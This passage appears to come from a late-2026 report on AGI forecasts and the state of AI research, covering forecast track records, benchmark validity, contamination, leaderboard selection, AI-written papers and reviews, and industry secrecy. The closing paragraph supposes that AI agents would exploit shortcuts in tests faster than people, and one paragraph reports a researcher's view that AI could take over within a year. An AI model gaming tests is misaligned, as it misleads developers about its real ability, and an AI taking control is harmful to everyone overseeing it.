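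Forecasts of driverless cars failed in a different way, because the ability itself arrived late. A reader commenting on Todd's March 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Musk repeatedly promised over a decade that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves. Waymo now runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, but only after many years in which prototypes drove well most of the time, which was not enough to remove the driver. The same problem applies to AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success, but if the same curve held at 99%, the horizon would be about seven seconds. The curve is unreliable so far from the measurements, but it shows why an agent that can finish impressive projects may still be unfit to work without supervision.

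The commenter thought Amodei was following Musk's pattern. In 2023 Amodei said something much like AGI was two to three years away, and 20 months later he gave the same estimate.

Amodei's forecasts about programming have done better, though still not well. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as a miss. But in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By his account, the forecast came true inside Anthropic about four months late, which fits Todd's rule, but most of the world's programmers were not working that way. That same month Amodei went further and predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start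 to finish within six to 12 months. That deadline is next month, and in October OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

Company leaders fare much worse in the ledger than in Todd's assessment. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its compilers deliberately collect the loudest predictions, so we would expect a poor record. They also count Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, although he wrote only that we "may" see this. Agents did arrive that year, with uneven results. Observer reports that OpenAI's web-browsing agent struggled to find users and that its shopping tool produced disappointing results for Walmart, while coding agents improved enormously.

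Some statements by company leaders can't be scored because they give no date. Altman, for example, told an interviewer that he could imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of today's economic tasks "in the not very distant future", Fortune reported.

Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* argues that early data had begun to support him by February 2026, citing 55,000 layoffs in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. This is weak evidence, because American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than falling sales. The forecast could still prove right by 2030, but if the change were going to happen within one year, the effect would be much larger by now.

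Hinton and Amodei both inferred what employers would do with AI from what a model could do. That inference has been the least reliable part of bold AI forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since they argue that AI will spread slowly. But they also have to account for AI revenue, which grew faster than superforecasters expected even though few employers had used AI to replace large numbers of staff.

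### The reversals of November 2026

After METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, several forecasters changed their predicted dates within days. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted it would five months later. Weeks earlier, Todd had estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

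Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) reported the change on 19 November in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, went furthest. He now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause in development, according to Mowshowitz.

These reversals count against the forecasters' previous, later dates, but they don't show that the new dates are right, since most of them rest on the same report. Some of these forecasters have also overcorrected before. FutureSearch found that several forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025, just as benchmark scores were exceeding expectations. Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting in the other direction. He would be surprised, but not shocked,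 if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Gary Marcus has the clearest record among the critics, and it is mixed. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast rapid AI progress in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus was proved wrong within 14 months. He also dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The scenario overestimated the pace of some developments in 2025 and 2026 and underestimated revenue growth, a respectable result for a month-by-month prediction. But Marcus objected mainly to its later predictions, including superintelligence by the end of 2027, which have not yet been tested.

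Marcus was right that AGI would not arrive in 2025, when Musk expected AI to be smarter than any person. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* lists forecasts that are not yet due. Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI before Donald Trump leaves office in January 2029. Marcus has ruled out AGI within the same period, so he and Altman cannot both be right if they mean the same thing by AGI.

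## Whether AI research is in good health

Many critics who call AGI forecasts hype also argue that hype is damaging AI research. They say it pushes researchers towards fashionable topics and lets them get away with careless experiments. They also say that papers now appear faster than anyone can review them, and that a few secretive companies control the most important work. There is evidence for all of these claims. But a field can have serious faults and still progress quickly, so it is worth checking the claims before asking whether they affect AGI forecasts.

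### Whether hype decides what researchers study

For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI asked its community about hype, and 79% of respondents disagreed that perceptions of AI's capabilities match reality. AAAI also asked, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" and 74% said that hype drives the directions of research. Another 12% said that theoretical work was suffering, and 4% said that fewer students were interested in academic research.

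Respondents could choose which parts of the survey to answer, and only 36% of the 475 answered this one. About 127 people, or 27% of everyone who took the survey, therefore blamed hype for the direction of research. Brooks, who chaired the chapter on hype, warns readers about this self-selection. People annoyed by hype had the most reason to answer, and the question presupposed that the mismatch does harm. AAAI's follow-up discussion wasn't a neutral sample either. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists four panellists, including Brooks and Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics of AI hype.

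When the London survey asked researchers an open question about what most worried them about AI, O'Donovan and colleagues classed only 5.1% of the answers as hype and 3.9% as the concentration of power. These results don't contradict AAAI's, because the London question asked for only one worry. AAAI collected its answers before spring 2025, and most forecasters underestimated what models would do over the following 18 months, so some of its respondents might judge the mismatch differently now.

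Neither survey shows that hype led researchers to worse topics. Money and excitement influence every science, and a researcher who switched to neural networks in 2013 because they were popular made a good choice. To show harm, critics would need evidence that the neglected topics would have produced more.

### Complaints about standards since 1976

Researchers complained about standards in AI long before the present boom. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He ridiculed researchers who list the faults in the first version of a program and treat the list as equivalent to having built the second.

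McDermott's most lasting idea was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that assumes what the researcher still has to prove. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something.

Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of AI tests, such as the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs outscored people on such tests, news outlets reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs often used statistical shortcuts to get the right answers, and they were far worse than people at reading in general. Language models have since become much better at it. So the names misled people about what programs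 could do at the time, but that wasn't evidence that programs would take a long time to learn to read well.

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he was objecting to the growing number of tricks that work well in practice but that researchers understand poorly. Dreyfus had used "alchemy" in 1965 to argue that AI's methods would never reach their goal, whereas Rahimi accepted that the methods worked.

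Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He also thought insisting on theory was dangerous. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, he wrote, because nobody could guarantee that training them would succeed, although in practice it often did. He compared those researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else.

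Since 2017, the labs have made enormous progress without a theory of why their methods work, which supports LeCun's main point. But the lack of theory causes problems. Steam boilers exploded regularly in the nineteenth century, when engineers could build them but didn't fully understand them. Developers today can predict a larger model's loss, but they can't reliably predict which abilities it will have or where it will fail.

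Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four faults that readers can look for in a paper, and included their own papers among the examples:

- Speculation that looks like explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a popular way to make training more stable, credited its success to reducing "internal covariate shift" but never defined the term precisely. Later papers repeated the explanation as fact, although other work suggests that it may be wrong.
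- Unclear sources of improvement. Several papers credited their gains to complicated new designs. When another team tuned the settings of all the models equally carefully, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best.
- Mathematics that impresses without clarifying. The paper on Adam, a widely used training method, included a theorem about a simpler kind of problem than the one Adam is mainly for. The proof later turned out to be wrong.
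- Misleading words. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but in many papers it now means predicting the answers in particular datasets.

Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts replied that a fast, careless field may learn more than a slow, careful one. For example, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest combined several techniques, and its creators didn't test the effect of removing each one. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the result was so important, and the experiments needed so much computing, that waiting for those tests would probably have harmed the field more than skipping them did. Lipton and Steinhardt accept this example, but answer that most checks take only a few extra days and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful studies.

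Other fields have weak standards too. McDermott ended his article by predicting that people in other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults". Lipton and Steinhardt mention a 2015 study suggesting that many published findings in psychology may not be reproducible. That doesn't excuse AI, but critics who say hype has made its research unusually bad would need to compare it with fields that have had no boom.

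### What benchmarks measure

AI researchers mostly judge progress by benchmarks, so the quality of benchmarks matters more than any other standard. In the same AAAI (2025) survey, 75% of those who answered the evaluation questions agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems is impeding research, and 8% disagreed. Forty percent said the biggest challenge in evaluation was a lack of suitable methods.

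*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, nearly all published between 2020 and 2024. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability the test claims to measure. A "reasoning" benchmark, for example, has low construct validity if a model can do well by recalling facts.

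The reviewers found that only 53.4% of the papers gave any argument or evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get, which can bias a test. For example, the American AIME mathematics exam forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

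Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 75%. The standard error of each score is about three percentage points, and that of the difference is about 4.5 points if the models' mistakes are unrelated. Two equally good models would differ by five points or more about a quarter of the time, so a paper's claim that the second model is better may be based on luck.

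The reviewers left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and they agreed only moderately when two of them judged the same paper. More importantly, the best-known evidence for short timelines doesn't come from this kind of benchmark. METR times people on the same tasks it gives AI models and publishes the uncertainty of its estimates, which most of the reviewed papers didn't do. Critics of METR's chart mainly object that its tasks are unlike real jobs, which is also a complaint about construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard validity checks to 56 benchmarks. It tests whether their scores rise and fall with scores on tests of similar abilities, and whether they can be told apart from scores on tests of different abilities.

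### How test questions leak into training

A benchmark can be well designed and still give a false result if a model has seen the questions before. This is called contamination, and it can happen without any intention to cheat:

1. Researchers publish a benchmark's questions and answers online so that others can use it.
2. People copy the questions into code repositories, forum posts and tutorials that explain the solutions.
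3. A developer collects a huge amount of text from the internet to train a model, and the copies are in it.
4. The model learns to predict that text, including the answers.
5. The developer tests the model on the benchmark, and the model partly recites what it has memorised.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, and a fifth of the questions have leaked. If it answers all the leaked questions from memory and solves 60% of the others, it scores 68%. A better model that can solve 65% and has seen none of the questions will score only 65%.

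Benchmark designers have two main defences against models training on the test questions. They can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every file that contains the questions. Developers can then filter any text with the string out of their training data, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. But the string doesn't help when somebody copies a question without it or rewords the question. Designers can also keep some questions secret and compare a model's scores on the secret and public ones.

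Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it a generally valid test but think that contamination has probably raised scores over time. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote a new set of similar problems. Several families of models did clearly worse on these, while many of the leading models did about as well as on the originals. So contamination was real, but it couldn't explain why the best models were good at school mathematics.

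A subtler form of this problem is harder to prevent. When hundreds of teams try to improve their scores on the same benchmark, they keep the methods that happen to suit it and drop the others. The methods gradually come to fit the benchmark better than the ability it is meant to measure, even if no model was trained on any of its questions.

There is a similar worry about FrontierMath, a benchmark that forecasters have relied on heavily. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI kept back. OpenAI said it had not trained models on the problems or solutions, but outsiders can't check this.

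The best answer to the worry about contamination is that models have solved problems with no known solution. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have leaked into a training set before November 2026, because none existed. Tristan Buckmaster's complaint against OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes problem is about the approach, not a finished proof. Computers can also check proofs line by line, which removes much of the risk that a careless referee will accept a wrong one. To judge models on medical advice or office work, we still depend on benchmarks and users' experience.

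### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also influence how others see their models by choosing which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. It uses a statistical method to convert the votes into scores, so that the gap between two models' scores gives the estimated chance that one beats the other. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

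*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

This happens because the best of several uncertain results is usually above average. If ten versions' scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 65 points, the best will on average be about 100 points above it. Some of the variation comes from real differences between versions, and a company does nothing wrong by releasing the best one. But some of it is luck in the voting. The researchers entered several private versions on the real site and found that a company can gain an advantage even when the versions are identical or almost identical. Smaller developers who submitted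 a single model had no such advantage.

This is good evidence that companies will exploit a weak ranking when they can. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of early AGI, because few forecasters base their dates on Chatbot Arena. METR runs its own tests, so a lab cannot simply choose its best result, although it can train its models on similar tasks.

### Papers and reviews written by AI

AI researchers usually post their papers online before anyone has reviewed them, mostly on arXiv, a free server that also covers physics, mathematics and other fields. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* described the limit as a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that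 submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. The limit may have had little effect on the total because most researchers never submitted more than two papers a month and co-authors can take turns submitting.

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, wrote in the introduction to the 2025 report that the number of papers and the speed of innovation were testing peer review. Conferences depend on volunteers to judge submissions, and some volunteers now use AI to write their reviews. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. In November 2025 *Nature* reported that Pangram Labs had analyzed reviews for ICLR, a leading AI conference, and judged that AI had written 21% of them entirely, compared with about 1% of the submitted papers. Pangram sells software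 that detects AI-written text, so it benefits from alarming results. Such software also makes mistakes, but even if the true figure were half as high, AI would have written about one review in ten.

AI can also write papers that get past reviewers. In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that one of three papers written by its system had passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences. Careful reviewers can still recognise weak AI-written papers, and the experts who reviewed such papers for Kapoor and colleagues rejected them. But a conference with tens of thousands of submissions can't find enough careful reviewers.

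Weak peer review does the most harm to people who can't check results for themselves, such as students, journalists and doctoral candidates who need publications to get a job. It affects frontier labs less, because they rarely wait for reviewers before using a method and will usually find out that a technique is useless when they train their next model. Some of the rise in submissions may be good work by researchers who used to struggle to write in English. But if AI writes both the papers and the reviews, peer review can't do its main job of directing readers to the papers worth reading.

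### Whether the field has become too narrow

Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* that funders should support alternatives to the current approach. Symbolic AI, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each seemed to begin a new age before a later approach overtook it. While an approach dominates, its supporters naturally emphasise its strengths, and its limits become clear only later. The group worries that the public and policymakers will conclude that "AI is done, except for the scaling."

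They describe six possible directions for research. These include neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and is the approach Marcus favours; embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world; and neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware that imitates nerve cells and needs far less power. The others are multi-agent, human-centred and quantum AI. The group points out that US federal money supported several earlier approaches long before anyone knew which would succeed. It wrote the paper for an organisation that represents American computing researchers, who would receive much of the new money, but the historical argument is sound, since neural networks were themselves an unfashionable alternative until about 2012.

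Many researchers share the concern. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents to the reasoning questions thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a human. The frontier labs spend most of their money on neural networks, so either these respondents or the labs are wrong about what human-level reasoning requires.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) links the narrowing to benchmarks. In basic science, researchers slowly work out which results matter through peer review and citation. A benchmark fixes the measure of success in advance, usually accuracy, and lets everyone compare results at once. This makes progress fast and easy to see, but it puts new methods at a disadvantage. They nearly always score worse at first than methods that thousands of people have spent years improving, even if they would eventually do better.

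The 2025 paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the field also has the wrong goal. It describes traps such as an illusion of consensus, in which researchers think they agree because they use the same word, and "generality debt", in which they put off hard decisions about design and ethics in the hope that a general system will make them unnecessary. It recommends more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Most AAAI respondents apparently agreed already. O'Donovan and colleagues quote a survey result that 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly.

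The boundary between the dominant approach and its alternatives has moved since 2025, however. Jensen and colleagues contrasted multi-agent AI with large language models, which they said typically work as single, centralised systems. A little over a year later, OpenAI used thousands of agents built on one of its models to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The labs also now use symbolic programs to check proofs, alongside neural networks. Private investors have funded alternatives too, including about $1 billion for LeCun's AMI. The field is therefore less narrow than a list of its most popular models suggests, but the labs have mostly chosen alternatives that make language models more useful. Neuromorphic hardware has had much less attention.

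### Concentration and secrecy

Companies have taken over the most expensive research. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from industry, up from 60% a year earlier. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

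Computing power explains much of this move. At $2,400 a day, the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses would cost $600,000 over 250 working days. That is enough to pay several doctoral students for a year, and it doesn't include the cost of training new models. A professor who wants to study how the largest models learn usually needs a company's permission and its computers. The AAAI report asks whether partnerships with industry could solve this problem or would create too large a conflict of interest.

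Companies also publish less about their best work. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, training data or computing power in its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Even METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, could publish only a redacted account of it. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as AI research becomes private, researchers and the public may lose the chance to discuss it openly.

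Secrecy harms science even when the company succeeds. Outsiders can't repeat an experiment without knowing how the company ran it, and several labs may waste money on the same failed idea because none publishes its failures. Losing researchers also affects teaching, since universities need people who understand current methods to train the next generation.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence against the claim that companies have shut everyone else out. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. A university team can examine its internal workings, retrain it and publish the results, which isn't possible with a closed model. However, downloading a model doesn't reveal its training data or the experiments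 that led to it. Universities also depend on companies to keep releasing models, and the companies could stop at any time. Academics remain influential in other ways, and the *AI Index Report 2025* found that they produced more of the most cited research than industry did.

### Whether weak research makes early AGI less likely

If benchmarks exaggerate models' abilities by a constant amount, AGI would only arrive later than forecast, but if the exaggeration is growing, part of the trend behind the forecast isn't real. The same applies to the gap between METR's results and agents' success at work.

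METR's time horizon, for example, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. Suppose that training on similar tasks makes the horizon overstate models' real ability by a factor that doubles each year. Real ability would then grow about fivefold each year, doubling every 5.1 months, and models would be able to do year-long tasks in about July 2029 instead of October 2028. An error of this kind would matter to anyone who has predicted a particular year, but it would not turn a forecast of a few years into one of several decades.

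Mitchell raises a problem that better measurement would not solve. She calls it a fallacy to assume that every improvement on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, and quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared it to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. A benchmark can measure improvement on a task perfectly without showing whether it leads to general intelligence. The argument was stronger in 2021, when different programs did most of the tasks she discussed, but one model can now do many of them. It still applies to anyone who treats a model's success in mathematics as evidence of how well it would do in nursing.

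Whether narrow research delays AGI depends on what AGI requires. If it needs an idea from outside the current approach, a field that has put most of its money and people into language models will probably find that idea later than a more varied one would. If current methods are enough, that concentration will bring AGI sooner. The narrowness of the field is therefore evidence that AGI is far away only for someone who already doubts that current methods are enough.

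Secrecy makes forecasts less certain. Outsiders may overestimate a lab's progress because it publishes only its successes, or underestimate it because its best models are still private, as happened with Anthropic before METR's report. Secrecy is a good reason to forecast a wider range of dates, but not to assume that AGI will arrive late.

Past complaints about AI research have also been a poor guide to what happened next. McDermott's 1976 article came before both the boom in expert systems and the AI winter that followed it. Rahimi's speech and Lipton and Steinhardt's paper came just before the fastest progress in the field's history. People who worry about the state of research also don't always think AGI is far off. David Danks, who helped write the case for funding alternatives, is one of the four San Diego academics who argue that AGI is already here.

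Weak standards could delay AGI directly. Many people who expect AGI soon think that AI will speed up its own development, which would require it to recognise which of its thousands of experiments have produced a better model. If the available tests reward shortcuts, agents will find them faster than people do, and their apparent progress will not carry over to work that matters. Proof checkers prevent this in mathematics, but open-ended work has no equivalent yet. AI may eventually learn to design better tests itself, but the tests it designed for METR in November weren't useful.
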